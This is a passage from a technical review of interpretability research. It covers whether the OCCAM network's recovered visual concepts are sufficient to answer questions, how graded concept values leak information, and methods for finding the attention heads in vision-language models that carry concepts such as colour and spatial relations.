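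One possible reason is how GQA's questions use property words. In CLEVR, a word such as "red" picks out objects, as in "the red sphere". GQA has such questions too, but Hudson and Manning also list forms like "Is the apple red?" and "Is the apple green or red?" To answer these, a network has to look at the apple whatever its colour. It may therefore learn to give apples high logits for both "red" and "green", and trees high logits for both "leafy" and "leafless". The attention would then indicate which objects a word could sensibly describe, rather than which it does describe. This would barely affect synonyms, which would still pick out the same objects as each other, but it would make alternatives such as "red" and "green" look alike. Wang and colleagues do not test this explanation, but one could check it directly by comparing the labels for words like "leafless" with the attributes that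 people recorded in GQA's annotations.

Han and colleagues also found categories harder than synonyms on GQA, although their system had labelled examples and a correction for word frequency. They tested it on word pairs whose relation was not given in training, where guessing would score 50%. On CLEVR it recognised synonyms with 100% accuracy and words in the same category with 99.3%. On GQA it scored 91.1% and 69.1%, while the better of two versions of BERT, which used no images, scored 83.1% and 68.2%. Visual information seems to have helped considerably with synonyms but hardly at all with categories. Their categories came from the dictionary database WordNet and included kinds of object, such as buses and trucks, so their results are not directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues.

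A further reason is that words can belong to the same category without excluding each other, although the two relations coincide in CLEVR. *Learning to Predict Visual Attributes in the Wild* (2021) separates these relations for 620 attributes. For example, "wooden" and "wicker" are both materials but overlap, while "wet" and "dry" exclude each other. The attribute types and most of the relations come from an existing list of attributes and two knowledge bases, WordNet and ConceptNet. The paper uses counts of shared objects only to find additional overlaps, such as "white" and "beige", which annotators often confuse. The resulting rules added 5.9 million negative labels to the training data (for example, an object labelled "wet" is also labelled "not dry"). This method avoids inferring exclusion from missing co-occurrences, but it relies on knowledge that people have already recorded.

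## Testing whether the recovered concepts are enough to answer questions

The categories that Wang and colleagues recovered from CLEVR are correct, but the labels on individual objects could still contain too many errors to be useful. To test this, they gave OCCAM only each object's recovered concepts and its relations to other objects, instead of visual vectors. If the concepts contain the information needed to answer the questions, accuracy should hardly change.

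### From visual vectors to lists of concepts

Algorithm 2 in the paper builds the lists with the winner-takes-all rule that causes problems with images of zebras. Each concept's score is the highest classifier output among its synonyms, and the algorithm sets only the highest-scoring concept in each super concept to 1. It applies the same rule to the relations of every ordered pair of objects.

A CLEVR object therefore gets fifteen zeros and ones, with exactly four ones (for its colour, shape, size and material). For every other object in the picture, it also gets one relation chosen from left and right and one from front and behind.

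The list always uses the option with the highest output, even if the classifier rejects every option. In a hypothetical case where an object's highest colour output is 0.3 for "cyan", the list describes the object as cyan and doesn't show that the output was low.

These lists can hold far less information than the vectors they replace. A visual vector has 512 numbers that can take any value, whereas the four property winners allow only 96 combinations. The relation entries give the order of objects from left to right and from front to back, but not the distances between them. The lists also leave out shading, texture and exact position.

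### Fitting the lists into the network

OCCAM's read unit takes vectors of 512 numbers, so Wang and colleagues add a concept projection module to convert the lists. One small network processes an object's properties and another processes its relations. The module joins the two results and passes them through five convolution layers, which combine each object's entry with those of its neighbours in the list.

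The layers have widths of 7, 5, 5, 5 and 5, so together they reach eleven places in each direction, just enough for each of the twelve slots to receive information from all the others. This mixing is useful because "left of object 3" is not very informative without a description of object 3. But it also means that a projected vector can describe more than its own object. When the concept version attends to the slot of a red cube, it may also retrieve facts about the cube's neighbours.

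Training has two stages, both using the original questions and answers. In the first, Wang and colleagues train only the projection module, so that the new vectors become similar to those the reasoning module already handles. In the second, they train the projection and reasoning modules together. The concept classifiers, the question encoder and the final answer layer stay fixed throughout.

### A small loss of accuracy

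Wang and colleagues ran both versions with eight reasoning steps, a compromise between accuracy and interpretability. The figures are from their 2021 paper.

| Questions | Visual vectors | Concepts only | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, all | 98.6% | 97.9% | −0.7 |
| Counting | 95.9% | 95.6% | −0.3 |
| Whether something exists | 99.8% | 98.7% | −1.1 |
| Comparing numbers | 96.2% | 97.3% | +1.1 |
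| Naming an attribute | 99.8% | 98.4% | −1.4 |
| Comparing attributes | 99.7% | 99.3% | −0.4 |
| GQA, validation | 63.8% | 63.1% | −0.7 |
| GQA, test-dev | 55.6% | 54.2% | −1.4 |

On CLEVR, accuracy fell most on questions that ask for an attribute. This is plausible, because if the list records a purple cylinder as brown, the network has no other way to find its colour. A wrong value for the requested attribute should nearly always produce a wrong answer, so with 98.4% accuracy, probably no more than about 1.6% of the requested values were wrong.

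Questions that compare numbers, such as whether there are more cubes than spheres, were the only type to improve. Wang and colleagues do not explain this. Clean lists may make objects easier to count, although the score for ordinary counting questions fell slightly. The improvement may also come from extra training, because the concept version starts from a trained reasoning module and trains it again, while the visual version is not trained again. If the extra training helped, replacing the vectors by itself lowers the score by more than 0.7 points. Training the visual version for equally long would show whether it helped.

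The validation set has about 150,000 questions, so chance variation in the questions can hardly explain a difference of 0.7 points. Variation between training runs might explain it, but the paper gives only one result for each version and no measure of spread. OCCAM with visual vectors scored 99.4% with twelve reasoning steps, so the number of steps matters about as much as the replacement.

### What sufficiency means here

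Wang and colleagues conclude that the recovered concepts are accurate and sufficient. In information theory, a representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information about the variable of interest, and minimal if it keeps only that, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, expresses the same idea for a set of concepts C, an input X and a label Y as

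I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0.

I is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The condition holds when the image adds almost no information about the label once the concepts are known. In VQA the question is also known, so it belongs after the bar with C.

The replacement test uses accuracy to check indirectly whether the recovered concepts are enough to answer questions. The result on CLEVR is strong because the lists have little room for anything except the named concepts. The lists evidently contain nearly all the information the questions need.

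However, CLEVR's design guarantees part of this result, because its generator computes every answer from the same properties and relations that Wang and colleagues recovered. A correct list of these is therefore enough to answer any CLEVR question. The test shows that the recovered lists are mostly correct and that a network can learn to use them, but not that fifteen properties and four relations would be enough to answer the questions people ask about ordinary scenes.

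GQA is less artificial, but a model can guess many of its answers from the question alone. The visual version of OCCAM scored 55.6% and the concept version 54.2%. If the 2019 figure of about 41% without the image also applies to test-dev, the image added about 14.6 points to the visual version's score and about 13.2 to the concept version's. The concepts would then preserve roughly nine tenths of that gain, which is a good result but less impressive than the 1.4-point drop suggests. Retraining could also hide some of the loss, because a reasoning module that receives poor concepts can learn to rely more on the question.

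The test also cannot show that the original network reasoned with these concepts. If researchers instead took each object's attributes from CLEVR's own scene files, a retrained reasoning module would probably do very well too, although no network's attention had produced those attributes. High accuracy after retraining is evidence about what a network can learn from the lists, but not about how OCCAM used its visual vectors before the replacement.

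### How graded values leak information

Wang and colleagues use graded, or soft, concept values for GQA. These values can carry information that the concept's name does not convey, a problem known as concept leakage.

Suppose the question is "What is this object?" and the answer is equally likely to be "grass" or "parrot". Both are green, so a hard value of 1 for "green" does not help. But if the classifier always gives about 0.97 for grass and 0.81 for parrots (invented values), a network can learn to tell them apart from these scores. A person reading the list would see two green objects and not know why the answers differ.

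According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), this happens because computing soft values projects the input onto a space with fewer dimensions, which preserves some of the input's structure. More concepts mean more dimensions, so more structure can survive. GQA's concept vectors are so long that Wang and colleagues do not print them in their worked example. A long enough list of soft values may nearly re-encode the original visual vector. The small loss of accuracy on GQA could therefore mean either that the named concepts are sufficient or that replacing the vector with them removed very little information.

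Most research on leakage concerns concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts from an image and then predict a label from those concepts alone. The concept version of OCCAM has the same structure, with a question as an additional input. Its classifiers are fixed before the reasoning module is trained on their outputs, so this later training cannot add extra information to the concept values. But the reasoning module can still learn to use extra information that the values already contain.

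### Measuring leakage

Accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes two models trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes. Both predicted every concept and label correctly. When each model's label predictor received the true concepts instead of the model's own soft values, one model was unaffected, while the other scored 67.4 percentage points below the same kind of predictor trained on true concepts. It had learned to depend on details of the soft values that true zeros and ones do not have.

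Parisini and colleagues propose a score that measures this directly. For concept i, with true value cᵢ, predicted value ĉᵢ and label y, the concepts-task leakage is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where H(y) is the initial uncertainty about the label. If the label is an even yes-or-no choice (one bit), the true value of "green" provides 0.10 bits about it and the soft value provides 0.35, the score is 0.25. These numbers are invented. A second score applies the same idea to what concepts reveal about each other. Both were close to zero for models with hard values. In 14 of 15 comparisons, leakage was higher when the set of concepts was incomplete, which is probably the case for GQA, since single words cannot describe everything in a photograph.

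CTL would be difficult to calculate for GQA because it requires the true value of each concept, and GQA records so few attributes per object that a grassy field may have no label for "green". Missing labels would make the true values look less informative than they are, so CTL would indicate leakage where there was none.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead measures what the soft values add when the hard ones are already known:

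I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

In the example of grass and parrots, the hard value leaves one bit of uncertainty and the soft value removes it, so the leakage is one bit. Measuring leakage this way needs no human labels if c stands for the classifiers' own rounded outputs. A rough version for GQA would be to run the replacement test with both soft and rounded values and compare the accuracies, but Wang and colleagues report only one set of GQA results. The comparison would give an upper limit on how much leakage helps accuracy, because some of the difference would be legitimate. For example, a value of 0.6 for "blue" may correctly indicate a greyish blue.

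Such estimates also depend on the classifier used to make them. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found on synthetic data that the choice of classifier affected how stable its measure was, and that the number of concept dimensions significantly affected leakage.

Another approach is to give a classifier only concepts that should be useless for predicting the label. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, rank concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label. Starting with the least relevant concepts, they test whether the predicted values predict the label better than the true values do. They count any advantage for the predicted values as leakage. In VQA, a concept's relevance depends on the question, so researchers could ask for the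 colour of a cup while giving the network only predicted values for shape and material words, then check whether it did better than with the true values.

### Is leakage always a fault?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when the concepts are incomplete, because a model limited to them cannot be accurate. In an experiment on bird species with only 22 concepts, a model that also had 500 unnamed values reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage. The two models used the named concepts in much the same way. On average, 4.31 of the five most important inputs for each species were the same in both models, about the same overlap as between two separately trained copies of the model without leakage (4.45). The overlap fell to 2.01 without a training term that rewards correct answers when the model receives the true concepts.

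Parisini and colleagues object that people cannot properly supervise a model whose decisions depend on hidden information. The two sides disagree mainly about how much accuracy is worth giving up for a complete explanation. Whichever side is right, the bird experiment shows that a model can be accurate with a concept list that is far from sufficient. In the replacement test, accuracy on GQA with soft values is therefore weak evidence that the named concepts are enough.

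### Three controls

*Shuffled concepts.* Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, retrained several models after randomly reassigning the concept labels among the training images. The labels then had nothing to do with the pictures, so a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than chance. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, a model with hard concepts fell to 1% accuracy, which is chance. A model with continuous values, based on the similarity between images and written descriptions, still scored 65.3%, almost the same as with the correct labels. This second model's concept values were fixed before it learned to predict the classes, so OCCAM's similar training order does not rule out leakage.

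Shuffling could test OCCAM in two ways. Retraining the concept classifiers on shuffled labels would test for leakage, since the concept names would be meaningless but the soft values could still differ from object to object. Pairing each question with the finished concept lists of a random other picture, then retraining, would measure how well the network can guess the answer from the question alone.

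Training the same projection and reasoning modules on the true properties and relations from CLEVR's scene files would show the best result this setup can achieve. If the modules also reached 97.9%, the recovered lists would be as good as perfect ones, and the lost accuracy would come from the conversion or the training. If they reached 99%, errors in the lists would account for about 1.1 points. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of comparison into a synthetic benchmark. The benchmark can present the same fictional robots as pictures or as tables of true concept values, which separates errors in detecting concepts from errors in using them.

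Researchers could also give the true labels to the network trained on recovered concepts, but only at test time. Accuracy should rise, because this would correct mistakes such as predicting that the cube and cylinder were each in front of the other. In Park's experiments, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 75.1% for the model with hard concepts. Correction made the model with continuous values less accurate. On an easier set with ten classes, its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8% after Park corrected 50 of its 143 concepts.

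Wang and colleagues already carry out most of the control without retraining, because their first training stage keeps the original reasoning module fixed, but they do not report the accuracy at that point. A score near 98% would show that the reasoning module's existing operations work on vectors built only from concepts, which would be better evidence about the original network than the published result. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the concepts might lack something the reasoning module needs or the projection module might have failed to produce suitable vectors.

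Even then, the projection module would have learned from the answers, and it could do some of the reasoning itself because it combines information from all the objects. A stricter test would train the module only to reproduce each object's original visual vector, without questions or answers. The fixed network would then have to answer using only the part of those vectors that the concepts can predict.

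## Finding the attention heads that carry concepts in transformer models

Wang and colleagues could query OCCAM with a single word because its read unit is almost the only place where a question word acts on the image. A vision-language model (VLM) has no such single place. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,152 heads in total. Researchers therefore have to find which heads to look at before they can read a concept from a VLM's attention.

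### What a head does in a VLM

A VLM's vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of patch vectors, which the language model processes along with the question's tokens. Each head computes a query qᵢ for token i, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ for every token j up to and including i. The attention logit is qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the dimension of the query vector, and a softmax turns these logits into attention weights Aᵢⱼ. The head averages the values using these weights, transforms the result, and adds it to token i's vector, which goes on to the next layer.

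A VLM head's attention is harder to interpret than MAC's for several reasons. The weights cover the text as well as the image, so a head can put all its weight on the text. An object usually spans many patches and has no logit of its own. A VLM head also has a separate attention map for every token after the image, whereas a MAC step has only one. In "What is the red sphere made of?", the same head may attend to the sphere from the word "red" and to nothing in particular from the last token before the answer.

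Question tokens pick up information from the image as they pass through the layers. Later heads can then read this information from the question tokens instead of the image patches, so a model may still answer correctly when one head can no longer attend to the image.

A head can "carry" a concept in different senses. It may attend to the objects a word describes, bring in information the model needs to produce the word, or have an output that resembles the word itself. The four methods below measure different things, so they may select different heads.

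### Ranking heads by attention to a known region

The simplest method uses pictures in which researchers already know where the target is, and measures how much of each head's attention falls there. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, write a head's score as

M = average over examples of (1/|Q|) Σ_{i∈Q} Σ_{j∈T} Aᵢⱼ.

T is the set of patches in the target region, and Q is the set of tokens whose attention is measured, such as the words of the question. The inner sum is the share of token i's attention that falls on the target. The rest of the formula averages this share over the tokens in Q and then over the examples. Researchers keep the heads with the highest scores.

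This method takes little compute because an ordinary run of the model produces all the attention weights. But it can only find heads for things that someone has already located. To find heads for "red", researchers would need pictures with the red objects marked, and Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid such labels.

Measuring attention to the target rather than to the whole image helps discount attention sinks. In a VLM, these are image positions that receive a lot of attention without carrying content relevant to the question, much like the first tokens in a language model. As an invented example, suppose a picture has six panels and researchers ask about each one in turn. One head always gives 60% of its attention to a corner patch in the leftmost panel. Another gives 30% to whichever panel the question is about and the rest to the text. The first head attends to the image twice as much,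 but its average score for the target is only 0.10, compared with 0.30 for the second.

Kadir and Sonntag tested whether heads that attend heavily to the image are important in Qwen3-VL-8B. They blocked attention to image patches in the 100 heads with the most of it while the model answered multiple-choice questions about photographs. This did no more harm than blocking random heads from the same layers. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* that a head's contribution to naming an object does not necessarily follow its attention to the image. They also found that a few background patches contributed to the answer along with patches of the object. Earlier layers can move information about an object into neighbouring patches, so attention outside the target region is not always a sink.

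### Estimating the effect of blocking a head

A more direct test is to block a head's attention to the image and see how much this lowers the model's score for a given word. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, a method whose name stands for "word-informed selection of heads", estimate this effect for every head. They compute the word's score o(y) at the head's own layer, using the step that normally turns the model's final vector into word scores (a technique called the logit lens). For a set R of image patches, the effect of blocking is

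Δ(R) = o(y) − o_blocked(y),

where o_blocked(y) is the score after the head's weights on R have gone to zero and its other weights have grown to fill the gap.

Measuring this directly would take a separate computation for each head and each word, and LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads. WISH uses gradients instead. Let Gⱼ be the rate at which the word's score rises as the head's attention to position j rises, and let Ḡ = Σₖ AₖGₖ be the average of these rates over all positions, weighted by attention. Here Aⱼ is the attention from the last token, which predicts the next word. If the patches in R have a total weight of a, blocking them multiplies all other weights by 1/(1 − a). Adding up the losses and gains gives

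Δ(R) ≈ Σ_{j∈R} Aⱼ(Gⱼ − Ḡ) / (1 − a).

In an invented example, a head gives 30% of its attention to a sheep, 20% to grass and 50% to text, and the gradients for the word "sheep" are 5, 0 and 1. The average Ḡ is 2, so the sheep contributes 0.3 × (5 − 2) = 0.9 and the grass 0.2 × (0 − 2) = −0.4. Blocking the whole image would lower the word's score by about (0.9 − 0.4)/0.5 = 1.0, and blocking only the sheep would lower it by about 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.3.

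WISH ranks heads by the second kind of figure, Δ(R₊), where R₊ contains only the patches with a positive contribution. This also limits the effect of many attention sinks. A sink has a large weight, but its contribution is negative or close to zero if extra attention to it does not favour the word.

The next step is deciding how many heads to keep. When the scores are sorted from highest to lowest, they typically drop steeply and then flatten into a long tail. WISH puts the cut-off at the knee, where the curve flattens. For the word "sheep" in one caption by LLaVA-1.5-7B, this method kept 71 of the model's 1,024 heads. The number can differ for each word, which is useful because Wahba and colleagues found that the best fixed number varied between models.

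Across six VLMs, blocking the heads that WISH selected affected the predicted word more than blocking heads chosen by five other criteria. Wahba and colleagues also combined the selected heads' gradients into heatmaps. In all six models, these heatmaps overlapped the named object better than every competing method's, by 1.1 to 10.3 percentage points on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with outlined objects.

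When a model wrote "a" before "horse", the heatmap for "a" already highlighted the horse. This complicates concept extraction, because a head selected for one word may be gathering information for the next. WISH could also miss heads whose contribution becomes useful only in later layers, because it measures the word's score at the head's own layer.

### Switching off many heads at once

Judging heads one by one can fail when several of them do the same job. Kim and colleagues asked VLMs to name the main object in a photograph and switched off one head at a time by replacing the image keys and values it read with averages. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score.

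Their alternative, head attribution, switches off many heads together, repeats this with different combinations, and fits a linear regression to the results:

π̂(x) = θ · x + b.

The vector x has one entry per head, which is 1 if the head is on and 0 if it is off. The answer's score π(x) is scaled so that it is 0 when every head is off and 1 when every head is on. Each coefficient in θ estimates how much one head adds to the score, averaged over many combinations of the other heads.

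Suppose two heads bring in the same information. In this invented example, the score is 1 with both on, 0.9 with only one on, and 0 with both off. Switching off either head alone lowers the score by only 0.1, so both look unimportant. A regression on all four on/off combinations gives each head a coefficient of 0.5.

The linear model fits surprisingly well, explaining more than 77% of the variance in the score on average for each of ten VLMs. Kim and colleagues then turned all the heads off and switched them back on in order of their coefficients. They reached 80% of the full score with fewer heads than when they ordered the heads by attention to the image, by single-head effects or at random.

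Many more heads had to be turned off before the score fell below 20%, and the gap was wider in larger models. A small set of heads can therefore be enough to name the object without being the only set that can. The important heads were mostly in the middle and late layers, and the models relied on similar heads for pictures of similar kinds of objects. This suggests that the heads respond to meaning, but the task tested only object names, not words like "red" or "left".

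The drawback is that an ordinary regression with 1,024 unknown coefficients needs more than 1,024 runs, and the coefficients describe only one picture and one answer at a time.

### Matching a head's output to words

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) examines what an attention head adds to the model's vectors, rather than where the head attends. It compares these additions with the word vectors that the model uses at its last layer to score each possible next token. If a head's output lies mostly along the vectors for "red", "blue" and "green", the head is probably related to colour.

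Let H be a table with one row per example, containing the head's output, and let D be a table with one word vector dⱼ per row. The method looks for a table of coefficients W with few non-zero columns, so that

H ≈ WD.

It builds the approximation one word at a time:

1. Compute the part of each output that the words chosen so far do not explain. Call it rᵢ for example i.
2. Add the word j with the largest value of Σᵢ |dⱼ · rᵢ|.
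3. Refit the coefficients of all chosen words by least squares, and repeat.

For one head in the language model Mistral-7B, this procedure returned "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February" as the top words. To find the heads for a particular concept, Basile and colleagues restrict D to a list of relevant words. They then rank the heads by how much of the variance in their outputs these words explain.

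They tested the ranking on captions generated by LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Reversing the sign of the outputs of 16 heads selected for colour removed almost all colour words, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. The caption "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" lost only "pink". Multiplying the outputs of the top 32 heads by five increased the number of colour words by more than 60%.

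Of the four methods, this is the closest to OCCAM's property words, but it starts from a list that already groups the colours together, and it finds heads for the whole category rather than separate heads for "red" and "blue". The caption experiment shows that the selected heads influence whether the model mentions colours. It does not test whether they register the right colour for each object, since a head that only prompted the model to include a colour word could produce much the same result.

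### Twelve rankings of the same heads

Even the simple attention ranking involves choices that could change its result. Kadir and Sonntag varied three of them in Qwen3-VL-8B:

- The question was either about a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or about a named object ("Find the truck.").
- The attention came from the last token of the prompt, from the words of the question, or from the tokens of the generated answer.
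- The pictures were strips of six comic panels or of six photographs.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 rankings, and they kept the top 100 heads from each. The table shows how many of these heads were shared by two rankings that differed in only one respect.

| Difference between the rankings | Heads shared out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Only the half of the data | 96–99 |
| Comics or photographs | 84 (median; range 78–91) |
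| Type of question | 55 (35–79) |
| Tokens whose attention counts | 49 (36–79) |

The rankings are highly repeatable, since two random sets of 100 heads would share only about nine. However, other reasonable ways of measuring attention can produce different rankings. Changing which tokens' attention was counted replaced about half of the heads. Researchers who report a model's visual heads therefore need to state how they measured attention.

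### Which heads does the answer need?

To see which sets of heads mattered, Kadir and Sonntag blocked each set's attention to the image on 400 multiple-choice questions about photographs. They compared how much this lowered the probability of the correct answer with how much blocking random sets lowered it. Each random set had the same number of heads in every layer as the selected set, but none of the same heads. Without this matching, a selected set might look special only because it came from layers where most heads matter.

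The p-value of a selected set is (b + 1)/(R + 1), where R is the number of random sets and b is the number of those that score at least as high as the selected set. With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048, which cannot remain significant after correction for 12 tests. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew 250 random sets for each of the two strongest rankings, which lowered the minimum to 0.004, or 0.048 after correction.

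Both of these rankings were based on questions about a named object and used attention from the words of the question. Blocking the heads they selected lowered the probability of the correct answer by 11.6 and 12.6 percentage points, after subtracting the small effect on mismatched photographs. Blocking random sets of heads had an average effect of almost zero, and the effects of the selected sets were 17 to 19 standard deviations above that average. The effect was still moderate. The model gave the correct answer a probability of about 88%, down from 99.5%, so other heads could supply most of what was needed.

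A second experiment used 120 grids of four photographs. Kadir and Sonntag hid from the selected heads either the photograph with the answer or another photograph, and measured the difference in the probability of the correct answer. Greying out the photographs for the whole model gave a difference of 0.716. Hiding them from only some heads would not be expected to give a larger one.

| Question used in the ranking | Attention taken from | Ranked on comics | Ranked on photographs |
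|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Last token | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Position | Question words | 0.194 | 0.222 |
| Position | Answer tokens | 0.226 | 0.268 |
| Named object | Last token | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Named object | Question words | 0.381 | 0.333 |
| Named object | Answer tokens | 0.247 | 0.181 |

The heads that attended to the target from the last token made almost no difference. One likely reason is that the question words had already collected the relevant information. In the multiple-choice test, blocking one of the strongest sets of heads only at the question and answer options had the full effect, while blocking it only at the last token had none.

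This could be a weakness of WISH, which uses only the last token's attention. However, choosing a letter and writing a word in a caption may use the image differently. In Kim and colleagues' object-naming task, image information reached the last token and the few tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, so the route this information takes seems to depend on the task or the model.

Question words almost always had an advantage over the last token. In Qwen3.5-9B, however, ranking by the last token's attention also selected heads that the model needed.

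### Why random heads steered as well

Steering tests whether a set of heads can change an answer, not whether the model needs them. Kadir and Sonntag gave the model four photographs, added 10,000 to the selected heads' attention logits for one photograph, and subtracted 10,000 for the others. After the softmax, nearly all of these heads' attention falls on the chosen photograph. They compared the probability of the correct answer when the heads attended to the correct photograph with its probability when they attended to a wrong one.

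None of the 12 sets steered answers significantly better than random heads from the same layers. The set with the largest loss in the multiple-choice blocking test scored 0.148 for steering, and the random sets it was compared with averaged 0.147. Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84. Kadir and Sonntag point out that two earlier studies of visual heads had each used only one random set for comparison. With a range this wide, comparison with a single random set can make almost any selected set look effective or ineffective.

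The intervention's extreme strength may explain part of this result. Forcing 100 heads to attend to one photograph feeds its content into the model through all of them, whatever they normally do, and stops them from attending to the text. Kadir and Sonntag used this strength because it was the default in earlier work. In a pilot with weaker steering, several selected sets seemed to differ from random ones. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on this test, but it only weakly suggests that the selected heads are no better than random ones at redirecting the model.

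### Binding heads and gaze heads

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a gentler intervention, activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B strips of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The two runs used different pictures and questions about different shapes, so the researchers could tell from the answer what the copied part contained.

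At the word for the shape, 16 "binding heads" match the request to the picture. Copying their outputs from another run made the model answer with the letter at the location found in that run in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers. The heads' queries contain the request, and the image patches' keys contain the picture's layout. Copying eight heads' queries transferred the requested shape in 81.0% of cases, and copying eight heads' image keys transferred the layout in 83.1%.

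This resembles OCCAM's read unit, which compares a word's vector with the vectors of objects. The binding heads also found the right panel when the question gave a colour instead of a shape. These heads would be a natural place to try OCCAM's method on a VLM, by collecting their logits for "red" or "star" over many pictures. Gandikota and colleagues did not test whether such logits form two peaks.

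Later in the network, 32 "gaze heads" use the result to retrieve the corresponding content from the picture. Copying their queries from the other run redirected the answer to that run's panel in 74.0% of cases, while copying the queries of random heads never did. This suggests that particular heads can redirect the model when the intervention stays close to the model's normal states. Selecting heads by their effects also worked better than selecting them by attention. The top 100 heads from an earlier ranking by attention included 23 of these 32 but redirected only 64.2% of answers.

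Gandikota and colleagues also tested whether gaze heads retrieve a word or something more general. They asked about coloured shapes in English, German, French and Chinese, then copied in the gaze heads' outputs from a run with a different picture and language. In 82.0% of cases, the model named the shape from the other picture, and it always answered in the language of its own question. For example, if the other run had a picture of a circle and a French question, a model asked in English would answer "circle", not "cercle". Copying the outputs of random heads had no effect.

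The language comes from 16 other heads. Copying their outputs changed the language in 95.3% of cases and never copied the shape. The gaze heads thus seem to carry something close to a concept in OCCAM's sense, where several words can express the same visual property. The evidence so far comes from a few simple shapes, and 18% of cases did not follow the pattern. Searches on other tasks found partly different gaze heads, so there may be no single set that carries every kind of concept.

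### How few heads handle spatial relations

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention in Space*, examined whether VLMs have separate heads for spatial relations. They collected 3,759 small questions and labelled each with the abilities it requires, such as spatial perception or arithmetic. They then trained a classifier to recognise these abilities from the heads' outputs and scored each head by its influence on the classifier. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 1% of heads passed the importance threshold for spatial perception, and fewer than 1% passed it for relational reasoning.

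Ma and colleagues conclude that spatial heads are scarcer than others and that this probably limits spatial reasoning. Their numbers only partly support this. About 3% of heads passed the threshold for recognising objects and scenes, but fewer than 1% did for arithmetic or for basic features like colour and shape. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, had found similarly small numbers for most abilities without treating space as a separate category. The claim that spatial heads are especially rare therefore rests mainly on comparing heatmaps by eye.

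Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 57.7% of spatial questions correctly with its spatial heads suppressed, against a reported 80.0% with random heads suppressed. But the paper also gives 80.0% as the accuracy of the unmodified model, and the two figures match for other models too, so it is unclear whether the random comparison was measured separately.

Better evidence that few heads matter comes from Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*. They used pairs of pictures in which two objects swap places, including scenes rendered with CLEVR's software. Copying one head's output at a time from one picture's run into the other's showed which heads could restore the original answer. They then replaced the outputs of the top heads with averages and measured what remained of the model's preference for the correct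 answer:

(F_H − F_∅) / (F_M − F_∅).

F is the difference between the scores of the correct and the opposite answer. The subscript H means that only the heads in H work normally, M means all heads do, and ∅ means none do.

Removing the top seven of Ministral3-3B's 832 heads typically left less than 10% of the preference. The same was true of removing the top twelve of InternVL3.5-4B's 1,152 heads and the top one of Gemma3-4B's 272. However, when only the top heads were kept, restoring half of the preference required at least 71% of all heads. A few heads are therefore indispensable, but they depend on most of the others.

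A model can perform well with few such heads. InternVL3.5-4B answered 96.5% of the direction questions correctly while relying heavily on about twelve heads, so scarcity alone is an unconvincing explanation for spatial errors.

Different relation words also shared important heads. In Ministral3-3B, six of the top ten heads were the same for left–right, above–below and front–behind. For each pair of relations, Stöhr and colleagues calculated the direction in which a head's output differed between the two answers, such as "left" and "right", then amplified each new output's deviation from average along that direction. Applying this to the indispensable heads raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 7.9 percentage points across the three models, while applying it to random heads did not reproduce the gains. Opposite words such as "left" and "right" therefore seem to correspond to opposite outputs of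 the same head, rather than to different heads.

### Heads that look left or right

Separate heads for left and right do appear in much smaller models. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained models to match captions to images, each a single row of ten pixels containing two objects. In a model with one layer and four heads, one head mostly attended to the object on the right, whatever it was, and the other three tended to attend to the one on the left.

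The model represents each pixel as the sum of a content vector E and a position vector P. The main part of the attention logits, with learned weights W, therefore splits into four terms:

(E + P)W(E + P)ᵀ = EWEᵀ + EWPᵀ + PWEᵀ + PWPᵀ.

EWEᵀ depends on what the objects are, while EWPᵀ depends on where they are. In the head that favours the right, EWPᵀ rises steadily from left to right. Removing EWPᵀ from all the heads lowered accuracy on new pairs of objects to nearly 50%, because the model could still identify the objects but not their order.

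Suppose content gives object A a logit of 1.0 and object B 1.5, and each step to the right adds 0.2 (invented numbers). If B is at position 2 and A at position 8, their logits are 1.9 and 2.6, so the head attends to A, the object on the right. If B is at position 4 and A at position 5, the logits are 2.3 and 2.0, and the head wrongly favours B. Such a head would have trouble with near-ties, as OCCAM did, although here the error arises because the logit combines an object's content with its position.

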